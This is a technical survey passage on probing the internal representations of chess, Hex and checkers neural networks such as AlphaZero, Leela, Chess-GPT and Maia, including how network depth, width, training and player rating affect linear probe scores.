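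The fall in probe scores in later layers is most surprising for piece counts. The difference in the number of pawns is an exact weighted sum of AlphaZero's input, with a weight of 1 for each of the player's own pawns and −1 for each of the opponent's, so a linear probe can read it directly from the input. An early layer may score high only because it preserves this information, and a low score in a late layer means that the network has made the difference hard for a linear probe to read.

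AlphaZero's design would make it easy to keep such a concept readable. Each block adds its result f to the activations z that it receives:

z(d+1) = z(d) + f(z(d))

For a probe with weights w, the total after the block is

w·z(d+1) = w·z(d) + w·f(z(d))

If the block adds nothing along the direction w, the last term is zero and the same probe works just as well one layer later. The score can fall only if the block adds something unrelated to the concept along w and doesn't make the concept equally readable along another direction.

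McGrath and colleagues suggest that the score may fall because later layers either discard the concept once it is no longer useful or re-encode it in a non-linear form. If a score fell and then recovered, we could rule out a complete loss of the information, because a later layer cannot recover what an earlier one has lost. We cannot rule this out for imbalance, because a linear probe still cannot read it from the last block.

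The formula for the value head gives mixed evidence. Imbalance briefly receives a small weight at about 32,000 steps, then returns to roughly zero. As McGrath and colleagues note, this fits the idea that AlphaZero discards imbalance. However, material and threats help predict the value head's output. Since the value head's only input is the activations of the last block, those activations must still contain something related to material and threats.

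However, the last block may no longer represent them separately. If a network adds up a player's advantages and keeps only the total, a total of 3 could come from extra material, threats or both. Each would have affected the evaluation, but nobody could recover either from the total. AlphaZero may also use features of its own that only correlate with Stockfish's terms. The falling scores are therefore compatible with both readings, and the correct one may differ between concepts.

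### A replication on Leela

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights, so Hammersborg and Strümke used Leela's T30 series, whose training checkpoints are freely available. They probed all 20 blocks at 12 checkpoints, choosing more from early in training, when the network changes fastest.

Eight of the nine sets of labels were for yes/no concepts: check, a mate threat, a material advantage, a threat to each side's queen (two concepts), doubled pawns for each side (two concepts), and an open file contested by both players' rooks. The ninth set was random.

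Leela's results closely resemble AlphaZero's. Leela first develops a strong representation of being in check, and soon afterwards of threats to the two queens. Concepts about pawns are easier to read in earlier layers. This shows that pawn concepts do not always score low, at least when the rule is as simple as two pawns on a file.

Hammersborg and Strümke compared Leela and AlphaZero by looking at the plots. They could not match the two networks step by step, because the number of games that went into each Leela checkpoint varies. We can compare the order in which concepts appear, but we can't tell whether Leela learned them sooner or later than AlphaZero.

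The replication shows that the main pattern doesn't depend on DeepMind's training run or code. It provides less evidence about the scores that fall, because none of the eight concepts is a term from Stockfish's evaluation. T30 also copies AlphaZero's design, so the replication doesn't test whether a network of another size or type would behave the same way.

### Smaller boards

In an earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained their own agents on small versions of chess with 4×5 and 6×6 boards. The small boards made self-play possible with the computing power of a small research group. They probed for material advantage, a mate threat, a threat to the opponent's queen, and check. There is no archive of human games on such boards, so they sampled positions from games between checkpoints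 of their agents and added random moves for variety. Each concept had 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples.

The 4×5 agent first developed a readable representation of material advantage. The threat to the queen became readable after roughly 30 rounds of training, and the mate threat after roughly 50. All the scores levelled off by about round 100. Being in check remained hard to read throughout, even though the agent had apparently learned to play very well, since the 4×5 game is a draw with best play and the agent drew almost all of its games against itself.

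The researchers had expected to find a clear representation of check, because being in check severely limits the legal moves. They suggest that they didn't find one because the ratio of legal to illegal moves is different on such a small board. Search may also play a role, because if the search program considers only legal moves, the agent can respond to every check without a network that detects it. Good play is therefore weak evidence that the network encodes check.

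The 6×6 agent developed a readable representation of check, mostly in the layers near the output, and it continued to improve throughout training. However, material advantage and mate threats were already readable before training. This is unsurprising for material, because comparing the two sides' pieces takes only a weighted sum of the input. The 6×6 network has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so help preserve the original board. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute the high untrained scores to these connections and to the network's larger size.

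The contrast between the two agents does not show an effect of network size, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters at every square of the board. A layer that turns 64 maps into 64 new ones with 3×3 filters has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights, not counting constants, whether the board is 6×6 or 8×8. A smaller board does reduce the number of activations and change the game.

The two agents also differ in several other ways:

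| | 4×5 agent | 6×6 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Filters per layer | 32 | 64 |
| Activations per layer | 640 | 2,304 |
| Skip connections | No | Yes |
| Self-play games in training | 25,000 | 200,000 |

Any of these differences could explain why check is readable in only one of them. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher would have to compare networks that have different numbers of filters but the same board, connections and amount of training.

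### Search and depth in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges with a chain of pieces. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied Hex agents trained by AlphaZero's method on a 9×9 board. Their main network has eight layers of 512 activations. Unlike AlphaZero's chess network, it has no built-in information about which cells are neighbours and has to learn this from the games.

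The nine concepts are patterns of pieces and empty cells. In a bridge, for example, two pieces have two empty cells between them, and filling either cell connects them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other. For each concept, the researchers generated about 2,500 boards by placing the pattern on an empty board and adding random enemy pieces. In the negative examples, they scattered the pattern's pieces.

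As a control task for measuring selectivity, the researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and fitted new probes. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but their patterns no longer mean anything in Hex.

Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the agents could use the concepts. They built boards on which an agent wins only if it responds correctly, such as by completing a bridge when the opponent attacks it. The agents began to pass these tests with search before their policy heads could alone. Performance on the tests also rose 5% above its starting value before the probe scores did.

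The way AlphaZero learns can account for this order. Training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the result of the game and v is the value head's prediction. In the second, π is the share that search gives to each move and p is the policy head's probability for it, so the network learns to copy the search. The last term penalizes large weights θ. The search can find a good move by trying out continuations, and the network gradually learns to predict that move from the position alone. Until then, the agent can use a concept that a probe cannot yet find in the network's activations. Lovering and colleagues do not claim to have established this causal link, and the order could be reversed, since the value head could in principle learn a concept first and guide the search to it.

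The formula also suggests why some concepts might never become easy to read. It rewards a win but not a quick win, so an agent that is winning anyway loses nothing by wasting a move, and AlphaZero's training does little to teach the network which moves are useless. In Hex, for example, a dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. A human player would consider this a basic concept, but the probes were less successful for dead cells than for most other patterns, and at the end of training the agent still played useless moves in about a quarter of the relevant tests.

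Probe scores also vary with depth in Hex. Four of the patterns, including the bridge, have a short-term version, which is connected to the edges and wins the game when completed, and a long-term version, which is useful but not yet decisive. The researchers probed dead cells and one related pattern only in the long-term form, and the three patterns that occur along the edges only in the short-term form. By the end of training, probes detected the long-term patterns best in the middle layers and the short-term patterns best in the final layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a short-term pattern may require information from more of the board, or may be stored near the output because it directly determines the next move.

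A third explanation is that the probe on a short-term board partly detects that one side is about to win, which the last layers have to make available to the value head anyway. The depth at which a probe does best would then depend on the situation as well as the pattern.

The researchers found the same division in networks with two and four layers, although a two-layer network has no clear middle. They also see it in the chess results, where check is easiest to detect in later layers and material imbalance in earlier ones, though they describe this comparison as informal. Mate threats, which need almost all of AlphaZero's network, also fit the pattern. The division would also explain part of the fall in the Stockfish scores if the later layers represent the immediate move at the expense of general features of the position.

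### Comparing networks at one layer or one checkpoint

Suppose the score for a concept in a 20-layer network peaks at 0.8 in layer 8 and falls to 0.4 in the last layer, while in an 8-layer network it rises steadily to 0.6 in the last layer. The concept seems clearer in the smaller network if we compare last layers, but clearer in the larger one if we compare best layers. Both comparisons are correct, because the last-layer score measures how easy the concept is to read just before the output and the best-layer score measures how readable the network makes it at any point.

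Probe scores can also vary with depth in networks trained without self-play. Lomasov and colleagues tested four layers of the largest searchless transformer. Their logistic probes for strategic themes were about 70% to 85% accurate in layers 2 to 5, but only 50% to 65% accurate in layer 15. Someone who probed only layer 15 might have concluded that the network encoded almost no information about these themes.

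No single depth suits every network. In a 15-layer Leela transformer, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tracks how strongly the moves favoured at each layer agree with Stockfish's concepts. These preferences fluctuate up to layer 5 and are fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 10. In Maia-3, which imitates human players, the relevant depth changes with the player rating given to the network, even though the weights stay the same. Litman removed attention heads one at a time and measured the effect on the score of a move. When the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the important heads increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by about half a layer for forks by other pieces. Litman did not measure probe scores, but the best layer for a probe could well shift in the same way.

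Probe scores also depend on the checkpoint. A probe on AlphaZero at 16,000 training steps would miss many concepts that are easy to detect at 64,000, and a probe on its later layers at a million steps would miss some that were detectable earlier. Comparing two networks after the same number of steps does not solve this, because one may learn faster. The 4×5 agent's scores had levelled off after 100 rounds, while the 6×6 agent was still developing its concepts after it had found a winning style of play.

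Taking the best score over all layers avoids missing a concept whose score peaks in an early layer, but it favors deeper networks, which have more layers to choose from. Lovering and colleagues report selectivity for the layer with the highest test accuracy, using about 500 test boards. If the true accuracy is 80%, a score on 500 boards has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If every layer had this accuracy, the best of eight independent scores would be about 2.5 points too high on average, and the best of two about 1 point too high. The difference between deep and shallow networks is probably smaller in practice, because all the layers share the same test boards and their errors are correlated. Choosing the layer on a validation set and scoring only that layer on the test set removes the bias.

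## How network size affects what a linear probe can separate

Even at a well-chosen layer and checkpoint, a probe may score lower on a small network than on a large one for reasons largely unrelated to what either network has learned about a concept. Size changes how many inputs the probe has, how many steps the network has for computing the concept, and how densely it must encode information. Larger networks also tend to play better and get more training.

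### What a larger network changes

Extra depth should help most with concepts that take several steps to compute. To detect that a black knight is pinned to its king, a network can find the white rooks, bishops and queens on a line with the king and check that the knight is the only piece in between. A language model such as Chess-GPT must also work out where the pieces are from a list of moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes find very little information about the board after only one layer of a chess language model. The depth needed also depends on the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer Othello network.

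A layer's width limits how many features it can represent separately. Suppose a layer has two activations but must represent three yes/no features: a pin, a fork and an open file. If the two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, the network can represent each feature as an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between the arrows, and add up the arrows for the features that are present. A probe for pins can use the pin arrow as its weights. A pin then adds 1 to the probe's score, and each of the other features subtracts 0.5. With a threshold of 0.25, the probe is right for seven of the eight combinations. It fails when all three features are present, because the arrows cancel and the activations are the same as in a position with none of them.

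If the three features seldom occur together, this compression barely lowers the probe's score. The score falls further as the layer gets narrower or the features get more common. A low score in a narrow network may mean that the network computed the concept but stored it in a space shared with many other concepts.

The effect of training is harder to separate from that of size, because developers usually train their larger networks more. Training can also have a large effect by itself. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess language models of identical size (12 layers, a width of 768 and 86 million parameters) on different games and with different training objectives. They then tested the models against an opponent that played random legal moves and tried to get the model to answer with an illegal one. Among models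 trained in the standard way, the opponent succeeded in 95% of attempts after training on 500,000 random games, 67% after 10 million random games, and 11% after 16 million human games. These figures measure legal play, not probe scores, but they show how much two networks of the same size can differ. If a larger network was also trained on more games, we can't credit its size with the whole improvement.

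### Cover's counting result

A wider layer also makes it easier for a probe to fit its training data by luck. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out exactly how much easier. Take N points in d dimensions and label each one yes or no, which can be done in 2^N ways. If the points are in general position, which on a flat sheet means that no three are on a line, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can reproduce is

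F(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. On the sheet, where d is 2, a straight line can reproduce all 8 labellings of three points. For four points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are the ones that put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class. For six points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of the 64 labellings, or half.

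The formula comes from adding one point at a time. Every labelling that worked for the old points still works with at least one label for the new point. It works with both labels if some boundary for the old points can pass exactly through the new one, because a tiny shift then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a fixed point uses up one dimension of its freedom, so

F(N+1, d) = F(N, d) + F(N, d−1)

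For the fourth point on the sheet, this is 8 + 6 = 14.

Dividing the count by 2^N gives the share of labellings that a boundary can reproduce. This share equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With d + 1 points or fewer, there are at most d tosses, so the probability is 1 and a boundary can reproduce every labelling. With 2(d + 1) points, there are 2d + 1 tosses, which give either at most d heads or at most d tails with equal probability, so a boundary can reproduce exactly half of all labellings. With more points, the share falls quickly.

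| Activations | Every labelling works up to | Half work at | About 1% work at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 257 positions | 514 | 570 |
| 1,024 | 1,025 | 2,050 | 2,160 |
| 16,384 | 16,385 | 32,770 | 33,200 |

Most of the probes described so far had enough positions to make a perfect fit to random labels practically impossible. Jiao and colleagues fitted probes with 1,024 inputs to up to 7,000 training positions. McGrath and colleagues used 16,384 inputs and at least 50,363 positions.

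The same procedure would be much less safe on a wider network. The transformer Leela-CF has 1,024 activations on each of 64 squares, or 65,536 per layer, so its halfway point is 131,074 positions. With 100,000 training positions, a probe without a penalty could fit almost any set of labels perfectly. The true limit may be lower, because real activations need not be in general position. If they all lie in a flat region with fewer dimensions, the relevant d is the dimension of that region.

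Cover's result applies only to the training positions, giving the chance that some boundary fits their labels. If the labels are random, that boundary will be right on about half of any new positions, whether the layer has 256 activations or 16,384. A wider layer therefore can't produce a high score on held-out positions through capacity alone.

A probe trained on too few positions is more likely to overfit on a wider layer, so a large network can score lower than a small one even if both encode the concept equally well. In that case, training the probe on more positions or with a stronger regularization penalty should raise the large network's score. An increase would suggest that the probe's overfitting caused the low score.

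### Pins in two sizes of the searchless transformer

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* is one of the few studies to look at the same tactical concept in two sizes of an engine network. The concept is the absolute pin, where a piece may not move because moving would expose its own king to a rook, bishop or queen. Most of the analysis uses the 270-million-parameter version of Ruoss and colleagues' searchless transformer, and part of it also covers the 9-million-parameter version.

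In the larger network, a linear probe for pins scored well above baselines that used the raw board, an untrained network or random labels. This is strong evidence that the larger network represents pins linearly.

The study then tested whether the network's output depends on this representation by using activation patching, which replaces or shifts activations while the network runs. It shifted the activations along the difference between the average activations with a pin and without one. This changed the network's estimate of the chance of winning, which is output as a choice among a set of ranges, or buckets.

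Two controls weakened the obvious conclusion. The study also shifted the activations by the same amount along a placebo direction for a broader concept, which is that the king is aligned with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, whether or not there is a pin. For example, a white rook on e1 and a black king on e8 are aligned even if two black pieces stand between them, in which case neither of those pieces is pinned. The placebo shift changed the output more than the shift along the pin direction did.

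The two directions were almost perpendicular, so a shift along one barely changes a probe's total along the other. The placebo's larger effect therefore can't come from adding "pin" to the activations as well. The network's value estimate is sensitive to directions other than the pin direction, so a change in the output is poor evidence that pins in particular affect the estimate.

Two directions in a wide layer can easily be almost perpendicular by chance. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.06 for the 9-million network's 256 activations and 0.03 for the larger network's 1,024. A random direction is therefore an easy control to beat, because it is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the network represents. The placebo is a harder test because it corresponds to something real on the board.

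The other control scored all the legal moves. The network's top-ranked move rarely changed, but its value bucket changed much more often. The searchless transformer evaluates each candidate move separately, so this can happen if the shift lowers all the estimates by similar amounts. For example, if three moves have winning chances of 62%, 58% and 40%, subtracting 10 points from each may change all three buckets but leaves the same move on top.

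In both network sizes, the probe did best at a different layer from the one where patching had the largest effect, so the mismatch is not limited to large networks. It possibly occurs because patching needs later layers that can still respond to the change, while a probe needs only a clear signal. Researchers who compare two networks at their best probe layers may therefore be comparing layers where the concept has little influence on the output.

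Comparing the smallest and largest networks can't show whether width or depth matters more for pins, because the largest has four times the width and twice the depth. It is also stronger. In a tournament without search, Monroe and colleagues measured ratings of 2044 for the 9-million network, 2257 for the 136-million one and 2299 for the 270-million one. Probing the middle network could help separate the two factors, since it has the depth of the smallest and the width of the largest. Adding width raised the rating by about 213 points and adding depth by only about 42, which is close to the margin of error, so comparing the two largest networks would come close to testing depth at equal strength.

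### Chess-GPT with 8 and 16 layers

Karvonen's two versions of Chess-GPT make a cleaner comparison because they differ in depth but not in width. Karvonen trained both for 600,000 steps on the same 16 million human games. The 16-layer network scores 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, which is rated at about 1300, and the 8-layer network scores 46%.

Karvonen fitted a separate linear probe for each square at each layer. Each probe classified its square as empty or as holding one of the 12 kinds of piece. Other probes classified a player as rated below 1550 or above 2050.

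| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, trained | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Squares, untrained | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Player's rating, trained | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Player's rating, untrained | 70.2% | 69.3% |

In untrained networks, doubling the number of layers barely changes the probe's score. The deeper network has an advantage only after training. On squares, that advantage is half a percentage point, which cuts the error rate by more than half, from 0.9% to 0.4%.

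The difference also looks larger for whole boards. Karvonen's first blog post on the project, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), describes a 50-million-parameter network that learned in a day to play at a rating of roughly 1300. The probe classified 99.2% of squares correctly. If errors on different squares are independent, the chance of getting all 64 right is 0.992^64, or about 60%. On the same assumption, the later scores of 99.1% and 99.6% mean that the probes get about 56% and 77% of boards entirely right.

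Errors are probably not independent. If the probe places a bishop on d3 when it is on e2, both squares are wrong. If all errors came in such pairs, 99.2% accuracy per square would mean about 77% of boards correct. Whether or not errors are independent, the average board has 64 × 0.008 = 0.51 errors, so at most 51% of boards can contain an error and at least 49% must be entirely right.

The improvement was uneven across pieces. Karvonen also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a piece's true locations that the probe finds with the share of the probe's answers that are correct. In the deeper network, the F1 score rose from 0.980 to 0.997 for the opponent's pawns and from 0.973 to 0.987 for the opponent's rooks. Overall, it rose in nine of the 13 categories, stayed the same in one, and fell slightly in three (both kings and the player's own pawns).

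The 8-layer network reached its best score for squares at layer 6, and the 16-layer network reached a comparable score only at layer 12, which is also three-quarters of the way through. Comparing both networks at layer 6 would have made the deeper one look worse at tracking the board. Training does not reward a network for working out the board early, so the deeper one may spread the same work over more layers. Karvonen notes that one might instead expect a network to work out the board as soon as possible and spend the remaining layers on choosing a move.

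Chess-GPT shows the same mismatch between reading and editing as the pin study. Karvonen deleted a piece from the 8-layer network's activations at one layer and checked whether the network's moves were legal on the altered board. The edit worked best at the fourth or fifth layer (the paper's table and its caption disagree). Both come before the layer where the probe was most accurate.

The comparison leaves some doubt about the effect of depth, because the deeper network also has twice as many parameters and plays better. There is also only one network of each depth. If two 8-layer networks with different random starting weights differed by half a percentage point, the gap between 99.1% and 99.6% would mean little. Sampling error in the test data is a much smaller worry, since the probes were tested on 10,000 games.

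### Four depths in checkers

A study of checkers covers more network depths. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained language models with one, two, four and eight layers, all with a width of 512, on the move records of 22,607 human games. The probes classified each of the 32 playable squares as empty, occupied by the player or occupied by the opponent. The table gives the best score over all layers.

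| Layers | Parameters | Trained | Untrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16M | 72.6% | 76.1% | −3.5 points |
| 2 | 6.3M | 79.2% | 76.4% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 12.6M | 80.0% | 76.1% | 3.9 |
| 8 | 25M | 86.6% | 75.7% | 10.9 |

The scores rise with depth, and the untrained networks again show that random layers don't explain the rise. The one-layer network's 72.6% is lower than its score with random weights, so training made the board harder to read. Without the untrained networks for comparison, that score could be mistaken for modest knowledge of the board.

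One layer can hold more information about the board than the one-layer network's score suggests, so that score alone doesn't show that one layer is too few to compute the board. After their first layer, the two-, four- and eight-layer networks score 77.4%, 79.5% and 78.3%, all higher than the one-layer network, which has the same width and has had the same number of steps. This is probably because the first layer of a deeper network prepares information for later layers, while the only layer of the one-layer network must produce the next character directly. The one-layer network also never learned to play a legal move, so its training may have failed.

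The amount of training also matters. After 300,000 steps, only 6% of the games that the two-layer network generated were fully legal. After 600,000 steps, 93% were, compared with 100% for the four- and eight-layer networks. A comparison halfway through training would have greatly understated what two layers can do.

A network could also get high probe scores while playing badly. Joshi and colleagues trained another eight-layer network on 16 million games of random moves. It produced very few legal moves, but its best probe score was 87.2%, slightly above that of the network trained on human games.

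### How much evidence there is

Karvonen's pair of networks appears to be the only published chess comparison that changes one dimension of size, keeps the training the same and gives a linear probe score for each network. It covers depth but not width. The pin study includes two sizes but mainly compares where their peaks lie. The checkers series supports an effect of depth, but in a simpler game.

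A larger set of chess language models could help separate the effects of width and depth. *ChessGPT Board Probes*, the description of a public collection of probes, lists three 16-layer networks with widths of 512, 768 and 1,024, and three networks of width 512 with 16, 24 and 36 layers. It states that larger models tend to represent the board better, but it gives only ranges: 75% to 99% for the later layers of trained networks and 65% to 71% for untrained ones. Readers therefore can't tell how much width or depth contributes. An older study, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), compared three sizes of GPT-2 trained on chess by how well they predicted the square a piece would move to. This measures the information that reaches the output, which may be less than a probe can read.

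The Leela and Maia-3 families both include networks of different widths that could be compared, but the interpretability work on them has concentrated on single sizes. Leela's two transformers have the same depth but different widths, and Miłosz and colleagues note that the interpretability results they build on come from the narrower one. The three Maia-3 networks predict human moves more accurately as width increases, with accuracies of 55.4%, 56.6% and 57.1%. Monroe and colleagues looked for interpretable features by training a transcoder, a tool that breaks a network's computation down into separate features, but only on the largest of the three.

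### A fair comparison of sizes

To compare sizes fairly, a researcher would fit all the probes to the same positions and labels, use the same split between training and test positions, and rescale the activations so that the penalty is equally strict for each network. It also helps to repeat the fit with increasing numbers of training positions. If the wider network's score is still rising at the largest number, its probe needs more data before the sizes can be compared.

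A researcher can equalize the number of probe inputs by projecting the wider network's activations. To compare widths of 256 and 1,024, the researcher multiplies each list of 1,024 activations by a fixed random matrix with 256 rows to get 256 weighted sums. If the network has separate activations for each square, applying the same matrix to every square preserves the information about location. Repeating this with several random matrices shows how much the score depends on the choice of matrix.

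A probe with weights v on the projected activations is still a linear probe on the original ones, because

v·(Rz) = (Rᵀv)·z

where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged. Projection therefore can't make a concept readable that was not linearly readable before, and it will usually lower the score. It also puts the wide network at a disadvantage. Training has taught the narrow network to fit what it needs into 256 activations, while the projection squeezes the wide network's activations together at random. At full width, with plenty of positions, the advantage is on the other side. If the wide network scores higher both ways, its larger number of inputs can't be the whole explanation.

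Researchers should compare each trained network with an untrained one that has the same size and design but random weights. They should report the trained score, its difference from the untrained score, and the error rate when scores are close to 100%. In Chess-GPT, the improvement over the untrained network is 24.1 points for 8 layers and 24.9 for 16, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the deeper network makes fewer than half as many errors. Training several networks of each size from different starting weights would show whether such a gap between sizes is larger than the variation between runs.

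When comparing networks of different depths, it makes sense to plot probe scores against how far through the network each layer is, since the best place to probe was three-quarters of the way through in both versions of Chess-GPT. The layer number still matters in convolutional networks, because information about a distant rook has to pass through a fixed number of blocks to reach a given square. Plotting the score at every layer lets readers make both comparisons.

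Finally, playing strength without search should be reported beside size, because size does not always predict it. Leela-CF and an older convolutional Leela network have 191 and 195 million parameters, but their policy heads alone are rated 2374 and 2096. Monroe and Chalmers report that their transformer matched earlier grandmaster-level transformers with 30 times less computation. Width and depth are safer descriptions of size than the parameter count, which can be uncertain. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives about 95 million parameters for the same Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues put at about 109 million.

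A researcher with saved checkpoints can compare a large network with a small one after equal training, then use an earlier checkpoint of the large network to compare them at equal playing strength. If a gap in probe scores disappears at equal strength, it was probably due to how well the networks play. If the gap remains, size is a more plausible cause.

Maia-3 would be a good place to test the effect of width, because its three networks have the same depth, training set and purpose. The smallest does use a simpler method to summarise the board for its attention heads, which Monroe and colleagues found lowers accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* reports that Maia-3's preference for a knight fork appears just after the attention step of block 5. Probes for forks around that block in all three sizes could show whether a narrower network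 computes the concept later, stores it less clearly or does neither.

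## Networks that play to win and networks that imitate people

An engine network has to find strong moves, while a human-imitation network also has to predict weak ones. One might expect a network that copies beginners' blunders to encode fewer concepts. If players rated 1100 often overlook an attack on their queen, a network that imitates them seems to have little need to detect the attack.

Even players rated 1100 sometimes save their queen when it is attacked, and stronger players usually do. A network that predicts moves at many ratings has to detect the attack to predict which players will respond to it. Perhaps a network could do without the concept of an attacked queen only if it learned solely from weak players who ignored such attacks.

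### Maia-2 at eleven ratings

In November 2026, Jiao and colleagues published a test of this question on Maia-2. The network has 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and the researchers always gave both players the same one. Changing the setting can change the predicted move, but the weights and the board stay the same.

The study compares two hypotheses. Skill-dependent knowledge encoding predicts that concepts become harder to read from the activations at lower skill settings. Skill-dependent knowledge externalization predicts that the concepts remain readable and that the setting changes how they influence the choice of move.

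To test the first hypothesis, the researchers fitted a separate probe for each of the 172 concepts at each setting and after each of the two transformer blocks, 3,784 in all. Mean accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy hardly depended on the rating, with a standard deviation across settings of 0.57 percentage points, averaged over the concepts.

Separate probes could hide a change if each setting encoded a concept along a different direction. The researchers therefore also applied each probe, without refitting it, to the activations from the other ten settings. Mean accuracy fell only slightly, to 95.6% and 95.4%. Probes from the highest setting still reached 93.2% and 92.8% on activations from the lowest.

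These results count against the first hypothesis, but Maia-2's design made a large change across ratings unlikely. The rating enters only through the attention queries, the numbers that determine which tokens each token draws on. The convolutional layers process the board before that, so their output is the same at every rating. The residual stream carries this output through both blocks, so a concept readable in the output stays readable unless the blocks overwrite it. Training discourages overwriting some concepts, because Maia-2's auxiliary head has to list the legal moves, which are the same at every rating.

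The study also reports no baseline from the raw board or an untrained network, and for most of its concepts a baseline would be high. For 128 of them, the label is yes if a given player's piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. A probe that ignored attackers and defenders and answered yes whenever that player had any piece on the square would get all the positives right. It would also get at least 75% of randomly drawn negatives right on average, because a player has at most 16 pieces on 64 squares. Its accuracy on balanced data would then be at least 87.5%, using only information that a linear probe can read from the raw board.

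So if Maia-2 lost all information about attackers and defenders at low ratings, accuracy on these concepts would fall by less than 10 points. The observed spread rules out a complete loss, but Maia-2 could still lose a little of this information.

### Scores that do change with the rating

When Tang and colleagues introduced Maia-2 in 2024, they found that some probe scores do depend on the rating. They fitted linear probes just before the rating enters the network and after the last transformer block. The probes detected whether the player had two bishops or could capture the queen about equally well at every rating. But after the last block, they predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation and its bonuses for White's pieces more accurately as the rating rose.

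The two studies are compatible. Jiao and colleagues used only yes/no rules about the current board, while the concepts that depended on the rating were Stockfish's evaluations. An evaluation combines many facts into one number, and a network can represent the same facts at every rating but combine them differently.

Maia-2's training may encourage this. Its value head learns from the results of human games, and a player with an advantage presumably wins less often among beginners than among experts. Encoding Stockfish's evaluation in a form that a linear probe can read would then help the network less at low ratings. So the first hypothesis may hold for evaluations even though it fails for simpler concepts.

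### Recovering the better move

To test the second hypothesis, Jiao and colleagues collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2's top move is a blunder at the lowest setting and becomes the best move at higher ones, without switching back as the setting rises. They defined a blunder as a move that reduces the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. In 93.6% of the positions, the moves at low settings fail to deal with at least one of the 172 concepts, for example by leaving a threatened piece undefended, while the moves at high settings deal with it.

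Such positions are unusual. Tang and colleagues found that changing the player's rating changes the predicted move at most 22% of the time.

The researchers then retrained Maia-2's policy head, a single linear layer with 8.2% of the network's parameters, to choose the best move at every setting. They trained a separate head for each of the 71 concepts with enough positions. The rest of the network stayed fixed, so its activations and their probe scores could not change.

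In a second experiment, they kept the original head and changed the activations instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They amplified the features most associated with each concept. As a control, they amplified randomly chosen features. The table shows how often the network's top move was the best one.

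| Rating | Original network | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Policy head retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Accuracy in the lowest band is only 14.4%, partly because of the selection criteria. The band combines two settings, and the selection required a blunder at the lower one, so accuracy there is zero. At the other setting, 1100–1199, accuracy is about 29%.

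Retraining the head nearly closed the gap between ratings. A head trained only on activations at the highest setting still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so most of the gain did not require training on low-rating activations. Amplifying concept features closed part of the gap but changed mean probe accuracy by only 0.86 points.

These experiments support the second hypothesis, because a linear formula can find the best move in many positions where Maia-2's own head blunders. They don't show that Maia-2 had already computed the best move at the low setting, because some of the improvement may come from training the new heads on best moves.

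The choice of positions may also have helped the new heads. All the positions for a given head share a concept, and the best move always responds to it. If the concept is an underdefended enemy piece on e4, for example, the best move captures on e4. The head can then improve greatly just by changing the constants it adds to the move scores so that it favours every move to e4. This shortcut would also explain why the new heads did worse than the original on other concepts' positions in all but the lowest band, a result that Jiao and colleagues interpret as evidence of concept-specific use. Retraining only the constants would show how much of the improvement comes from the shortcut.

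The study also compares rating settings within one network, not separate networks. Maia-2 was trained on games by players of all ratings, so the weights that encode a threat at the 1100 setting come partly from the games of much stronger players. We therefore can't infer from the result what a network trained only on weak players' games would encode, or whether Maia-2 encodes fewer concepts than an engine network.

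### Knight forks in Maia-3

Maia-3 could provide a stricter test of the first hypothesis. Monroe and colleagues attach the players' ratings to the input for every square, so the ratings can influence every layer. Litman studied forks in Maia-3 with the logit lens and ablation instead of probes.

The logit lens applies the policy head to the activations of an earlier layer as if they came from the last layer, which gives each move a score at that depth. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (2026), Litman applied it to 500 knight forks of king and queen in the smallest Maia-3, set to a rating of 2700. About 92% of the forks first passed a fixed score threshold just after the attention step of block 5, the sixth of eight blocks, compared with 18% of the second-best moves in the same positions.

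Litman then removed the enemy queen from the boards, so that the same knight move only gave check, and about 70% of the moves still passed the threshold at that point. When Litman instead moved the king away, so that the knight attacked only the queen, 32% passed. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the check.

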